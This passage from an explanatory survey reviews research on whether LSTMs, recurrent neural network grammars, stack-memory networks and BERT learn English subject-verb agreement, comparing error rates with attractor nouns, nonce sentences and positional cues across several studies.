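Both types of network made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, but the difference was slight in the LSTM and large in the simple network, whose error rate reached 60 percent with four plural attractors. The simple network was therefore much worse with singular subjects than its average error rate suggests.

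Bernardy and Lappin extended the comparison to other networks, using their larger corpus. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, did about as well as the LSTM. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in layers and has no recurrence, was less accurate. Bernardy and Lappin called their results "broadly compatible" with the 2016 results, but they could not reproduce the nearly perfect accuracy on problems without attractors. They suggest this may be because their corpus was larger and less filtered. Linzen and Baroni still count the convolutional network as a success, and take it as evidence that the 2016 result did not depend on particular features of the LSTM.

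Linzen and colleagues tested whether a network would learn the rule better if it saw fewer easy sentences. They trained a number prediction network only on problems with at least one intervening noun, whether or not that noun was an attractor. They used 20 percent of the roughly 226,000 such problems in the corpus, or about 45,000, which was little more than a third of the usual training set. Even so, the error rate with one attractor fell from 4.1 to 3.0 percent. It fell only mildly with more attractors, and when they trained a network on grammaticality judgments in the same way, errors increased slightly. They described the improvement as quantitative rather than qualitative.

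A later experiment gives reason for caution about even that improvement. Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal (2020), in *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well*, trained networks only on sentences with at least one attractor and tested them on easy sentences too. They compared these networks with others trained on an ordinary sample of the same size.

| Network and test sentences | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, attractor sentences only |
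|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model, no attractors | 2% | 11% |
| LSTM language model, three attractors | 22% | 5% |
| LSTM grammaticality judgment, no attractors | 3% | 40% |
| LSTM grammaticality judgment, three attractors | 18% | 3% |

The grammaticality network performed close to chance on sentences with no attractor, though a network that had learned to find the subject should have little trouble with them. It was not simply choosing the opposite of the nearest noun's number, because over 30 percent of the intervening nouns in its training sentences had the same number as the subject. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned subtler shortcuts that suited their training sentences. The gain in the 2016 experiment could likewise reflect a better fit to hard sentences rather than a better grasp of the rule.

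### What the remaining errors looked like

Most of the number prediction network's errors must come from sentences without attractors. Only about 5 percent of the test problems have an attractor. At an error rate of around 6 percent, those problems would contribute about 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate of 0.83 percent.

Linzen and colleagues read a sample of 200 from the 8,890 problems that most of their 20 trained networks got wrong. Many were straightforward attraction errors, and others were hard to interpret, but some had recognisable causes.

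Some of the networks' errors involved noun-noun compounds, in which one noun modifies another. In "conservation refugees live in a world colored in shades of gray", the networks predicted a singular verb, as though "conservation" were the subject. Agreeing with the nearest noun would have given the right answer here, so the networks had not adopted that rule. Like relative clauses that lack "that", compounds have no function word to show how the nouns are related. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned a fair amount of syntax but relied too heavily on function words.

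Other errors involved verbs that look like plural nouns. In "the ship that the player drives has a very high speed", the networks predicted a plural verb even though the sentence has no plural noun. They may have treated "drives" as the plural of "a drive", which would make it an attractor. "Lands" may have had the same effect in a sentence about "the area where the lander lands". The parser would not have counted either word as an attractor, so these errors raise the error rate for supposedly easy problems.

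In some sentences, the subject's number was hard to identify. "Aircraft" has the same form in the singular and the plural, and the networks wrongly chose the singular in "Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks". In "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", the writer used a singular verb because they thought of the paragraphs as one amount of text, but the words before the verb gave little hint of this. The main direction of variation in the networks' embeddings separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly, so such errors don't reflect a general failure to learn which nouns are plural.

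### The two conclusions

Linzen and colleagues concluded that LSTMs "can learn to approximate structure-sensitive dependencies fairly well given explicit supervision". The word "approximate" is apt because the network's accuracy fell as the sentences became more complex. The researchers added that more expressive architectures might be needed to eliminate the errors altogether, and they left open whether the result would hold for other constructions and languages.

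The second conclusion is that the language modelling objective is "not by itself sufficient for learning structure-sensitive dependencies". For tasks in which syntax matters, such as translation, they proposed training a network on language modelling and a grammatical task together. In their introduction they went further, writing that the results suggest an LSTM needs explicit supervision to learn agreement. They thought this made the LSTM less plausible as a model of how children learn language.

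The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. Training one LSTM that handles most sentences with four attractors is enough to show that an LSTM can learn to do so, and the researchers trained 20. The second conclusion is a general claim about a training objective, but it rests on the failure of two language models. The researchers had trained one of these only once, with 50 hidden units, and had taken the other ready-made. A single language model that handled attractors well would refute the claim. In 2018, Kuncoro and colleagues reported such models, as did Gulordava and colleagues, whose team included Linzen.

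## Was the failure caused by the training objective, model size or missing structure?

Linzen and colleagues blamed the training objective for their language models' poor results. But the small model's size or training might also have been at fault, or LSTMs might need some way of representing phrases. In 2018, two groups repeated the test with better language models, and one also tried models that build phrases explicitly.

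### Two reruns with better language models

Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTM language models on about 80 million words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They tried 68 combinations of settings, including network size, learning rate and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. The networks had up to 650 hidden units, and larger ones tended to have lower perplexity.

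They tested one of their best models on the 2016 problems, using only sentences in which every word between the subject and the verb was in the model's vocabulary. They sampled 2,000 sentences each with zero, one and two attractors, and kept all 1,329 with three and all 347 with four. Because the training text and the test sentences both came from Wikipedia, they removed 187 test sentences that also appeared in the training text.

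The model made far fewer errors than the Google LM had in 2016 and came close to the number prediction network. So a network can learn a good deal about agreement just by predicting words. The cause of the 2016 failure is less clear, because this model was also trained on about 25 times as much text as the 2016 training sentences contained. Gulordava and colleagues suggested careful tuning as an explanation but left the exact cause to later work.

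Kuncoro and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They used the same training sentences, training-test split and vocabulary as the 2016 study, with 10,000 words plus part-of-speech tags. They tuned the training settings and then varied the number of hidden units. The table gives error rates by number of attractors, with ≈ marking estimates. The 6.8 percent for the 2016 model is its overall error rate, which Kuncoro and colleagues list under zero attractors.

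| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 LSTM, 50 units | 6.8% | 32.6% | ≈50% | ≈65% | ≈70% |
| New LSTM, 50 units | 2.4% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| New LSTM, 150 units | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| New LSTM, 250 units | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| New LSTM, 350 units | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Google LM, rerun | 2.8% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
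| Character LSTM | 1.2% | 5.5% | 11.8% | 20.4% | 27.8% |

The model with 350 units did better than the 2016 number prediction network, which had error rates of 4.1 percent with one attractor and 17.6 percent with four. The improvement held when Kuncoro and colleagues trained their best LSTM ten times from different starting weights, with error rates between 13.0 and 15.3 percent on sentences with four attractors. Language modelling was sufficient, at least on this test, where the subject is often also the first noun.

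### Size, training settings and the objective

Kuncoro and colleagues emphasise capacity, meaning the number of hidden units, but in their results the way the network was trained seems to have mattered more. With four attractors, a new model of the same size as the 2016 model had an error rate about 35 percentage points lower. Increasing the number of units from 50 to 350 lowered it by another 21 points. With one attractor, the error rate fell by about 25 points at the same size and by only 5 more with the extra units.

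The new models used a learning rate of 0.2 that fell after ten passes through the data, a dropout rate of 0.2 and batches of ten sentences. The comparison doesn't show which of these settings made the difference. Since Linzen and colleagues trained their language model only once, an unlucky run could also have contributed.

Extra units helped mostly with the hard sentences. Going from 50 to 350 units lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point on sentences without attractors. Nearly all of the gain came by 250 units.

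The language modeling objective still made agreement harder to learn, but a moderately larger network could make up for it. With 50 units, the new language model made about twice as many errors as the 2016 number prediction network of the same size, both with one attractor and with four. The language model needed 150 units to roughly match that network. This fits the argument by Linzen and colleagues that a language model has to use much of its capacity for other words.

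*Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020) reports on a larger LSTM language model, with 1,500 units, that got 2.8 percent of problems wrong with one attractor and 8.9 percent with four. But these figures come from comparing whole sentences, so words after the verb may have helped the model.

### Why the Google model lagged behind

Although the Google LM was far larger and trained on far more text, it made more errors than the 350-unit model at every number of attractors. Kuncoro and colleagues suspect this was because its training text differed from the test sentences. Jia describes the Google LM's training text as mostly news, whereas the test sentences come from Wikipedia. The smaller model's training text closely resembled the test because it consisted of Wikipedia sentences that the 2016 researchers had picked for containing a present-tense verb. In their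 conference slides, Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that training settings matter too, and that capacity and the amount of text are "not the full story".

None of this explains why the same model, the Google LM, had error rates more than twice as high in 2016, both with one attractor and with four. Both groups gave the model the original words rather than tags, so that was not the reason. The groups may have run or scored the model differently, but the cause is unknown. The discrepancy matters because the Google LM was the main evidence in 2016 that a bigger language model would not solve the problem.

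### Why reading letter by letter was harder

Kuncoro and colleagues also trained a language model that predicts one character at a time. Melis and colleagues had set a record on another benchmark with the same design, which has 1,800 hidden units. This model can use the final "s" in "keys". It did slightly better than any of the word-based models with no attractors, but with four attractors its error rate was twice that of the 350-unit word model.

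The likely reason is that the subject and verb are further apart for a character model. In "the keys to the cabinet are", three words separate them, but a character model has to process 16 letters and spaces. It must also learn which strings of letters form words before it can relate one word to another. Kuncoro and colleagues had predicted this result because they assumed that LSTMs give too much weight to recent input. An LSTM with that bias should make more agreement errors when more steps separate the subject from the verb, even if the sentence is the same.

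### Adding a second training task

Before these reruns, Goldberg and Linzen from the 2016 team had studied with Enguehard whether richer training would help. In *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017), they examined whether the remaining errors of number prediction networks came from the LSTM itself or from weak supervision, since one singular or plural label per sentence gives a network little information about its structure.

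Their second task was supertagging, in which the network labels every word with a detailed grammatical category. The category for "smile" shows that it needs a subject on its left, and the category for "build" shows that it also needs an object on its right. Once every word is labeled, the sentence can be parsed in only a few ways. The labels don't distinguish singular from plural, so they can't reveal the answer to the agreement task.

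The researchers used an LSTM with 500 hidden units. In one setup, they trained it on both tasks at once by minimising a weighted average of the two losses:

L = L₁/(1 + r) + r L₂/(1 + r)

where r sets the weight of the second task relative to the first. In the other setup, they trained the network on one task and then used its weights as the starting point for the other. The two methods worked about equally well.

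Supertagging reduced the overall error rate on number prediction from 2.04 to 1.24 percent. On constructed sentences with an attractor in a relative clause, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 76.2 percent. The benefit was especially large when the network had little agreement data. With only 1 percent of the corpus, accuracy on problems with four attractors was 20.4 percent without a second task and 51.2 percent after supertagging. Pre-training on ordinary part-of-speech tags with grammatical number removed raised accuracy to 40.1 percent, so much of the improvement didn't require detailed information about sentence structure.

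These results show that an LSTM can represent more syntax than it learns from verb number alone. But the network learned the supertags from sentences that people had annotated, so the results don't show that it can do this without human annotation.

Enguehard and colleagues also combined number prediction with language modelling, using 50 hidden units and about 61,000 sentences with at least one intervening noun. Trained only as a language model, the network did barely better than chance and worse than the rule "agree with the nearest noun". Joint training made its word probabilities almost as reliable on agreement as the number prediction network's answers, but r was 100, so about 99 percent of the weight in the loss went to agreement. Adding language modelling also raised number prediction accuracy from 90.2 to 92.6 percent.

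This supports the 2016 paper's proposal to combine the two kinds of training. But the LSTMs that Kuncoro and colleagues trained a year later did well without any grammatical labels, so the extra supervision helps but isn't necessary.

Researchers can also change the objective without adding labels. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* describes discouraging a network from relying on short word sequences by training it to give low probability to artificial text from a trigram model, which chooses each word based only on the two before it. For the LSTM with 1,500 units, this reduced the error rate from 8.9 to 6.2 percent with four attractors and from 12.9 to 7.0 percent with five. With no attractors, the error rate rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percent, because short sequences are a good guide when the subject is close to the verb. Even a large language model with ordinary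 training had evidently relied on short sequences to some extent.

### Recurrent neural network grammars

Kuncoro and colleagues next asked whether a model that builds phrases would do better still. They used the recurrent neural network grammar, or RNNG, which Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*. An RNNG produces a sentence together with its tree. It keeps its unfinished work on a stack, a list in which the model adds and removes items only at one end, and it has three kinds of action:

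- Open a phrase of a given type, such as a noun phrase.
- Write a word.
- Close the most recently opened phrase and combine its parts into one item.

The table shows how an RNNG handles "the keys to the cabinet". S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase. An opening bracket marks an unfinished phrase, and braces mark a finished one.

| Steps | Actions | Stack afterwards |
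|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Open S, NP and NP | (S · (NP · (NP |
| 4–5 | Write "the" and "keys" | (S · (NP · (NP · the · keys |
| 6 | Close NP | (S · (NP · {the keys} |
| 7–8 | Open PP, write "to" | (S · (NP · {the keys} · (PP · to |
| 9–11 | Open NP, write "the" and "cabinet" | (S · (NP · {the keys} · (PP · to · (NP · the · cabinet |
| 12 | Close NP | (S · (NP · {the keys} · (PP · to · {the cabinet} |
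| 13 | Close PP | (S · (NP · {the keys} · {to the cabinet} |
| 14 | Close NP | (S · {the keys to the cabinet} |
| 15 | Open VP | (S · {the keys to the cabinet} · (VP |

Every item on the stack is a vector. An LSTM reads the stack and summarises it in a hidden state h, from which the model calculates the probability of each possible action:

P(action) = softmax(W h + b)

If the action is to write a word, another softmax gives the probability of each word in the vocabulary. At step 16, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

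Composition happens whenever the model closes a phrase. The model removes the phrase's items from the stack and passes their vectors, along with one for the phrase type, to another LSTM. As *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search* (2018) explains, this LSTM reads the list in both directions and reduces it to a single vector, which the model puts back on the stack. The first published results came from a version with a bug in the composition code. Dyer and colleagues later fixed the bug and reported better results.

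By the time the model reaches the verb, "cabinet" is no longer a separate item on the stack. Its number can affect the model's prediction only if it survives three compositions, first in "the cabinet", then in "to the cabinet" and finally in the whole phrase, while the number of "keys" has to survive only two. The last composition combines a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase. The correct verb form doesn't depend on the number of a noun inside a prepositional phrase like this one, so the composition LSTM can learn to discard it. The same LSTM composes every phrase, so what it learns from one sentence carries over to others.

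An RNNG has only one vector for the whole subject phrase, and it will predict verbs better if that vector contains the head's number, though nothing in the design forces the model to keep it. *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* (Kuncoro et al., 2016) reports evidence that RNNGs learn to represent a phrase mainly by its head. The phrase structure helps an RNNG keep "cabinet" from overwriting the number in its memory, whereas an ordinary LSTM has to learn when to do this without that help.

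### Trees without composition

Unlike an ordinary language model, an RNNG learns from trees and has a composition step. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kuncoro and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM on linearised trees, in which the brackets and phrase labels appear as extra symbols among the words. Both models have the same information about the tree, but before the verb in the cabinet sentence, this LSTM reads a sequence of 15 symbols, while the RNNG has three items on its stack.

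The trees alone didn't help this LSTM. With several attractors, it did about as well as an LSTM that read only words, and it did worse than the RNNG at nearly every number of attractors. With four attractors, the RNNG had an error rate of 9.4 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for the best LSTM language model. With zero or one attractor, the RNNG was slightly worse than the LSTM language model. Kuncoro and colleagues attribute this to the RNNG's extra actions, since even in "the keys are" it has to close one phrase and open another between the subject and the verb.

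The trees came from a separate parser. Jia points out that this parser read the whole sentence, including the verb, so its trees could have leaked information about the right answer. Kuncoro and colleagues reply that such a leak would also have helped the LSTM trained on linearised trees, which didn't benefit.

They also repeated the test with trees that the RNNG built itself. The RNNG kept several candidate trees as it moved through the sentence and used the most probable one when it reached the verb. It did this separately for the singular and plural verb. The error rate with four attractors was 7.1 percent on a random sample of 500 sentences. The difference from the earlier 9.4 percent could be due to chance. The RNNG had learned from the outside parser's trees during training, but it didn't need that parser during testing. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) presents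 a later version that infers the trees from the words.

### The order of building

The RNNG described above works top-down, opening each phrase before writing the words inside it. Kuncoro and colleagues designed two alternatives. A bottom-up model writes "the" and "keys" first and only then decides that the last two items form a noun phrase. A left-corner model writes "the", opens a noun phrase around it and then continues with "keys". All three write the words in the same order, but they have different items on the stack when the verb is due:

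- Top-down: (S · {the keys to the cabinet} · (VP
- Left-corner: (S · {the keys to the cabinet}
- Bottom-up: {the keys to the cabinet}

The next table gives error rates averaged over ten training runs, so its top-down figure for four attractors differs slightly from the 9.4 percent above. Its perplexities cover the trees as well as the words.

| Model | 2 attractors | 3 attractors | 4 attractors | Perplexity | Average stack depth |
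|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | 5.8% | 9.6% | 14.1% | – | – |
| Top-down RNNG | 5.5% | 7.8% | 8.9% | 94.9 | 12.3 |
| Left-corner RNNG | 5.4% | 8.2% | 9.9% | 95.9 | 11.5 |
| Bottom-up RNNG | 5.7% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 96.5 | 7.4 |

Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that top-down building suits agreement best, perhaps because the model commits to a verb phrase before it has to choose the verb. The advantage with four attractors is statistically significant but small. One percentage point is about six of the 561 test sentences, and results for the same model typically varied by about that much between training runs. Having composition at all made a much bigger difference, as all three versions beat the LSTM by at least four points.

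### Stack memory without trees

A model can also have a stack without being given any trees. In 2018, *Memory Architectures in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, by Yogatama, Miao and colleagues, compared three kinds of memory. An ordinary LSTM has sequential memory, which it updates at each word. A network with random-access memory can look back at any earlier state. A network with stack memory adds new items on top and must remove them to reach older ones. In the cabinet sentence, it could in principle put "to the cabinet" on top of "the keys" and remove it before the verb, but it has to learn when to do so from the words alone. Yogatama and colleagues also let the network remove a varying number of items at each step, which improved its performance further.

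The stack models had the lowest perplexity on two standard text collections, and the models with added memory set a new record on the 2016 agreement problems. Kuncoro and colleagues note that the stack's advantage over the ordinary LSTM and random access grew with the number of attractors. With five attractors, the RNNG reached 91.8 percent accuracy, up from the previous best of 88.0 percent by Yogatama and colleagues. A stack therefore provided much of the benefit of an RNNG without a parser.

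Later experiments found smaller gains. *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (2019) compares three stack networks with an LSTM on number prediction. All four were about 98.9 percent accurate overall. On sentences with two attractors, two of the stack networks reached about 92 percent and the third 89.9 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for the LSTM. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), LSTMs with a stack were nearly perfect on clauses nested as deeply as those in their training data and did better than the other networks. But no network truly generalised to deeper nesting, which a full grasp of the rule would require. DuSell and Chiang (2023) have since applied the idea to transformers in *Stack Attention*.

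### Does lower perplexity mean better agreement?

Gulordava and colleagues found a strong relationship between the quality of a language model and how well it handles agreement. They trained 68 LSTMs in each of four languages and compared each model's perplexity, which is lower for better language models, with its accuracy on their own agreement sentences. The correlation ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy rose in a straight line as perplexity fell. Squaring the two correlations shows that perplexity accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in accuracy in Hebrew and 61 percent in English. The researchers concluded that learning syntax is a natural part of becoming a better language model.

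Kuncoro and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared different kinds of model.

| Model | Perplexity | Agreement with several attractors |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM on words | 72.6 | Worse than the RNNG |
| RNNG | 77.9 | Best |
| LSTM on linearised trees | 79.2 | About the same as the LSTM on words |

The perplexity of an RNNG is hard to calculate, because the model gives a probability to a sentence x together with one particular tree y. The probability of the sentence alone is the sum over all possible trees:

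P(x) = Σ P(x, y)

There are far too many trees to add up, so Kuncoro and colleagues estimated the sum from 100 sampled trees per sentence. Such estimates tend to overstate perplexity slightly, which may account for part of the gap between the RNNG and the LSTM but is unlikely to hide a large advantage for the RNNG. Dyer and colleagues had found that RNNGs were better language models than sequential recurrent networks, so the ranking may also depend on the text and on how well the researchers tuned each model.

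The two findings are compatible. Gulordava and colleagues compared LSTMs that differed in size and training settings, while Kuncoro and colleagues compared models with different designs. A change that makes an LSTM better at predicting words in general will often improve agreement too. But difficult cases of agreement barely affect perplexity, so an RNNG can do much better on them than an LSTM and still have higher perplexity.

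Even among LSTMs, a small difference in perplexity can accompany a large difference in agreement accuracy. According to the slides by Kuncoro and colleagues, going from 50 to 150 hidden units changed perplexity by only about 10 percent but halved the error rate with four attractors. In the joint training experiment by Enguehard and colleagues, the language model became much better at agreement, but its perplexity showed no clear improvement.

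## Do the networks use syntax or simpler cues?

Kuncoro and colleagues' best LSTM language model chose the right verb in about 86 percent of the problems with four attractors. It could have achieved that score by identifying the subject, or by relying on cues that usually lead to the same verb, such as which nouns and verbs tend to occur together or which noun comes first. Researchers have tested whether models rely on such cues by building sentences in which the cues don't help.

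### Sentences without meaning

If a network gets "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, it should do worse when the words no longer fit together. Gulordava and colleagues tested this with their nonce sentences, in which random words replace the original content words. They excluded replacements that often belong to another part of speech, because a word like "states" can be a plural noun or a singular verb. They also required at least three words between the two words that had to agree, since a model can learn neighbouring pairs such as "dogs bark" from simple counts.

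The researchers compared the LSTM with three simpler models. The first always chose the more common of the two forms. The second was a 5-gram model, based on counts of short word sequences, and the third was an LSTM that saw only five words at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the original sentences before the slash and the nonce sentences after it. The figures for both kinds of LSTM are averages over the five best models.

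| Language | Original sentences | More common form | 5-gram model | Five-word LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 54.6 / 54.1 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 81.8 / 78.0 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2 / 54.0 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 91.5 / 85.7 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

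The full LSTM was about 7 percentage points less accurate on nonce sentences in three of the languages and 14 points less accurate in Hebrew, but it still scored well above the 5-gram model. Word associations therefore can't explain most of its success. The results are weaker evidence that it tracks agreement over long distances. In Hebrew and Russian, the five-word LSTM scored within about 3 points of the full one on nonce sentences, so most of the useful information was close to the verb or other word being tested.

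The English average is misleading because it combines two constructions whose results moved in opposite directions. In the first, a clause separates the subject from its verb, and in the second, two verbs share a subject, as in "it presents the case for marriage equality and states".

| English construction | Original | Nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb with a clause between them | 89.6% | 68.7% |
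| Two verbs joined by a conjunction | 67.5% | 82.5% |

Judging from the averages, about 25 of the 41 original sentences must belong to the first construction and 16 to the second. Accuracy rose in the second because some of the original sentences were ambiguous, and the random replacements tended to remove the ambiguity. In "if you have any questions or need", for example, "need" could also be a noun. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement itself fell by 21 points. That figure is rough because there are so few sentences, but it suggests that the English model relied on familiar word combinations more than the overall drop of 7 points implies.

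Lack of meaning may not be the only reason for the drop. The replacements could also break grammatical requirements, as in "it stays the shuttle", where "stays" has an object it can't normally take. A network that had learned how "stay" works might get the sentence's structure wrong as a result. People also did somewhat worse on the Italian nonce sentences than on the originals.

### How word associations can help

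Bernardy and Lappin had already suspected that networks use the meanings of words, because their number prediction networks did worse when part-of-speech tags replaced most of the vocabulary. The networks seem to extract abstract patterns gradually from the contexts of individual words, and Bernardy and Lappin concluded that they don't pick up these patterns efficiently even when the input marks them explicitly. Accuracy also rose as the word vectors grew from 17 to 50 and then to 150 numbers, but 450 brought no further benefit. Bernardy and Lappin acknowledge that the networks might also have used meaning more directly, to judge which noun was a likely subject for the verb.

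A learner that relies on word associations can also learn a rule. Hobbs and McCoy (2026) propose in *Collocational bootstrapping* that the associations can lead it to the rule. In "the dog on the couch barks", a learner who often meets "dog" with "barks" could guess that the verb belongs with "dog" rather than "couch". After many such guesses about different words, it could notice what the sentences have in common and apply that pattern to new words.

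They tested the idea by training small transformers on an artificial language with 40 nouns and 40 verbs. All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, so agreeing with the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun always gave the same verb. Each verb had 30 possible subjects, and the other 10 nouns never appeared in a sentence with it. The researchers varied how strongly each verb favoured particular subjects. The probability of its r-th most common subject was

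f(r) = K / r^α

where K makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 0, all 30 subjects are equally likely, at about 3 percent each. If α is 1.4, the most common subject has a probability of about 41 percent and the second about 15 percent. If α is 3, the most common subject accounts for about 83 percent.

The hardest test sentences were like "by the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". The subject is neither the first nor the nearest noun, both other nouns have the opposite number, and none of the three had appeared with "hunt" in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect when α was about 1.4 and poor when α was much lower or higher. When α was low, nothing in the training sentences showed which noun the verb belonged with, and when it was high, the models learned specific word pairs and didn't extend the pattern to new pairs.

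Hobbs and McCoy then examined 4.7 million utterances adults addressed to children. For the 100 most common verbs, the best-fitting α was 1.43. They treat the close match with caution because their artificial sentences differ from real speech in many ways.

The experiment shows that a network can use associations during learning and still handle new pairs of words afterwards. But the artificial language was so simple that a narrower rule than subject-verb agreement would also work. A network could ignore every noun that comes right after "by the" or "near the", which leaves only the subject. This rule wouldn't help with relative clauses, which the language didn't have.

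### The first noun

Nonce sentences can't show whether a network relies on position, because replacing the words doesn't change the position of the subject. Position is a useful clue in the 2016 study, where the subject is the first noun in about 80 percent of the problems with several attractors.

As a rough calculation, suppose a network always makes the verb agree with the first noun, and that in the 20 percent of cases where the first noun isn't the subject, it has the same number as the subject half the time. The error rate would be about 10 percent. With two attractors, the best LSTM language model had an error rate of 5.7 percent, which is lower than this rule could achieve. With four attractors, its error rate was 13.8 percent, so the rule could account for all of its success.

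Nothing in the design of a recurrent network favours grammatical rules over rules based on position. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers found that recurrent networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that are found in no human language and that people struggle to process. Success on English sentences is therefore not evidence that a network is biased towards the kinds of rules that human languages use.

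In a 2018 workshop paper, Kuncoro and colleagues tested the role of position by adding a control condition in which the first noun was no longer a reliable clue to the subject. They concluded that some of the LSTM's apparent skill with attractors came from remembering the first noun. They thought this clue was much less likely to affect experiments with people.

Kuncoro and colleagues also ran the control on the RNNG, their model that builds phrases. The first noun is less useful to an RNNG, because the model turns an opening phrase such as "in the garden" into a separate item before it reaches the subject. They argued that tests without such clues better distinguish models that have learned the right generalisation from those that have overfitted to surface patterns.

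### Results by construction

Marvin and Linzen generated sentence pairs from templates, which removed several clues at once. They tested an LSTM language model that used Gulordava and colleagues' training text and settings, and a second LSTM that also learned supertagging. People recruited online judged the same pairs.

The next table gives their accuracies in percent. The last two columns show what two simple rules would score, given that each construction has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. The tested verb is in italics.

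| Example | LSTM | LSTM with supertagging | People | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author *laughs* | 94 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 99 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 50 |
| The senator smiles and *laughs* | 90 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| The manager writes in a journal every day and *likes* to watch television shows | 61 | 81 | 82 | 50 | 100 |
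| The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 57 | 69 | 85 | 50 | 100 |
| The officers that love the skater *smile* | 56 | 74 | 88 | 50 | 100 |
| The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50 | 57 | 85 | 50 | 100 |
| The farmer the parents love *swims* | 52 | 52 | 82 | 50 | 100 |
| The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 84 | 89 | 78 | 100 | 50 |
| The farmer the parents *love* swims | 71 | 81 | 79 | 100 | 50 |

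The LSTM's scores on these sentences are much closer to those of the nearest-noun rule than to those of the first-noun rule. In the rows where the nearest-noun rule scores 50 percent, the LSTM never got above 61. It clearly wasn't following the first noun, because that rule would get "the farmer near the parents smiles" right every time, and the LSTM got only 57 percent. It also did very well on "the bankers knew the officer smiles", where the first noun is the wrong one.

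Marvin and Linzen also broke down the results for sentences like "the author that the minister likes laughs" by whether each noun was singular or plural. The last column gives calculated results for a hypothetical model that agrees with the nearest noun half the time and chooses the singular the other half.

| Subject | Noun in the relative clause | LSTM | People | Hypothetical mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
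| author | minister | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| author | ministers | 51% | 90% | 50% |
| authors | minister | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| authors | ministers | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The mixture fits the LSTM's results well without using the subject. A model that identified the subject reliably would have high accuracy in all four rows.

The scoring method may make the LSTM look worse than it is. Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences, so words after the verb could affect the result. They note that the LSTM typically gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences with this kind of relative clause, despite its poor score. Their sentences also offered few clues from meaning. They suggest their sentences are harder than the ones Gulordava and colleagues found in a fairly small treebank.

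A single average would hide most of this variation. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) objects to studies that treat syntax as one thing that a model either has or lacks. A high score on sentence pairs that test one construction suggests that a model can handle that construction, but the same model may fail on another. The LSTM's scores of 94 percent on simple sentences and 50 percent on relative clauses support this point.

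The difficulty may arise partly because the training text has few sentences that rule out the shortcuts. *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful* (2020) reports that extra training on a small number of constructed sentences made models without built-in phrase structure substantially more robust. These models may still not have learned the general rule. When Bansal and colleagues trained networks only on sentences with attractors, the networks became worse at easy sentences.

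### Unlikely verbs

Even in the simplest sentences, the LSTM's accuracy depended on the verb. Marvin and Linzen found that it was 100 percent for "is" and "are" but only 60 percent for "swims". A model with a fully abstract rule would treat all verbs alike once it knew their singular and plural forms.

Newman and colleagues looked at this more closely in transformers. One of their examples involves BERT, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. In "the senators that the skater ___ are young", the missing verb should be singular to agree with "skater". BERT assigned these probabilities to three of the verbs it considered most likely:

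| Verb | Singular form (correct) | Plural form (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 0.200 | 0.048 |
| encounter | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| see | 0.057 | 0.019 |

BERT preferred the correct form of all three, so it would score 1 if each verb counted equally. Weighting the verbs by probability gives

(0.200 + 0.057 + 0.057) / (0.314 + 0.090) ≈ 0.78

which is the chance of a correct form if BERT filled the blank with one of these six words. The original templates used "like", "hate" and "love" instead. BERT wrongly preferred "like" to "likes" and scored 0.67. A test with a short list of verbs can therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

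On sentences with object relative clauses, BERT scored over 94 percent for the verbs it considered most likely, which together made up the top 90 percent of its probability. It scored under 80 percent for verbs from the bottom 0.001 percent. BERT may have learned agreement separately for different verbs and contexts, or it may have a general rule but assign very small probabilities unreliably, so that a slight disturbance changes which of two verb forms ranks higher. In either case, text that BERT generates would rarely reveal the weakness, because the model would almost never choose such unlikely verbs.

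### Unfamiliar combinations of words

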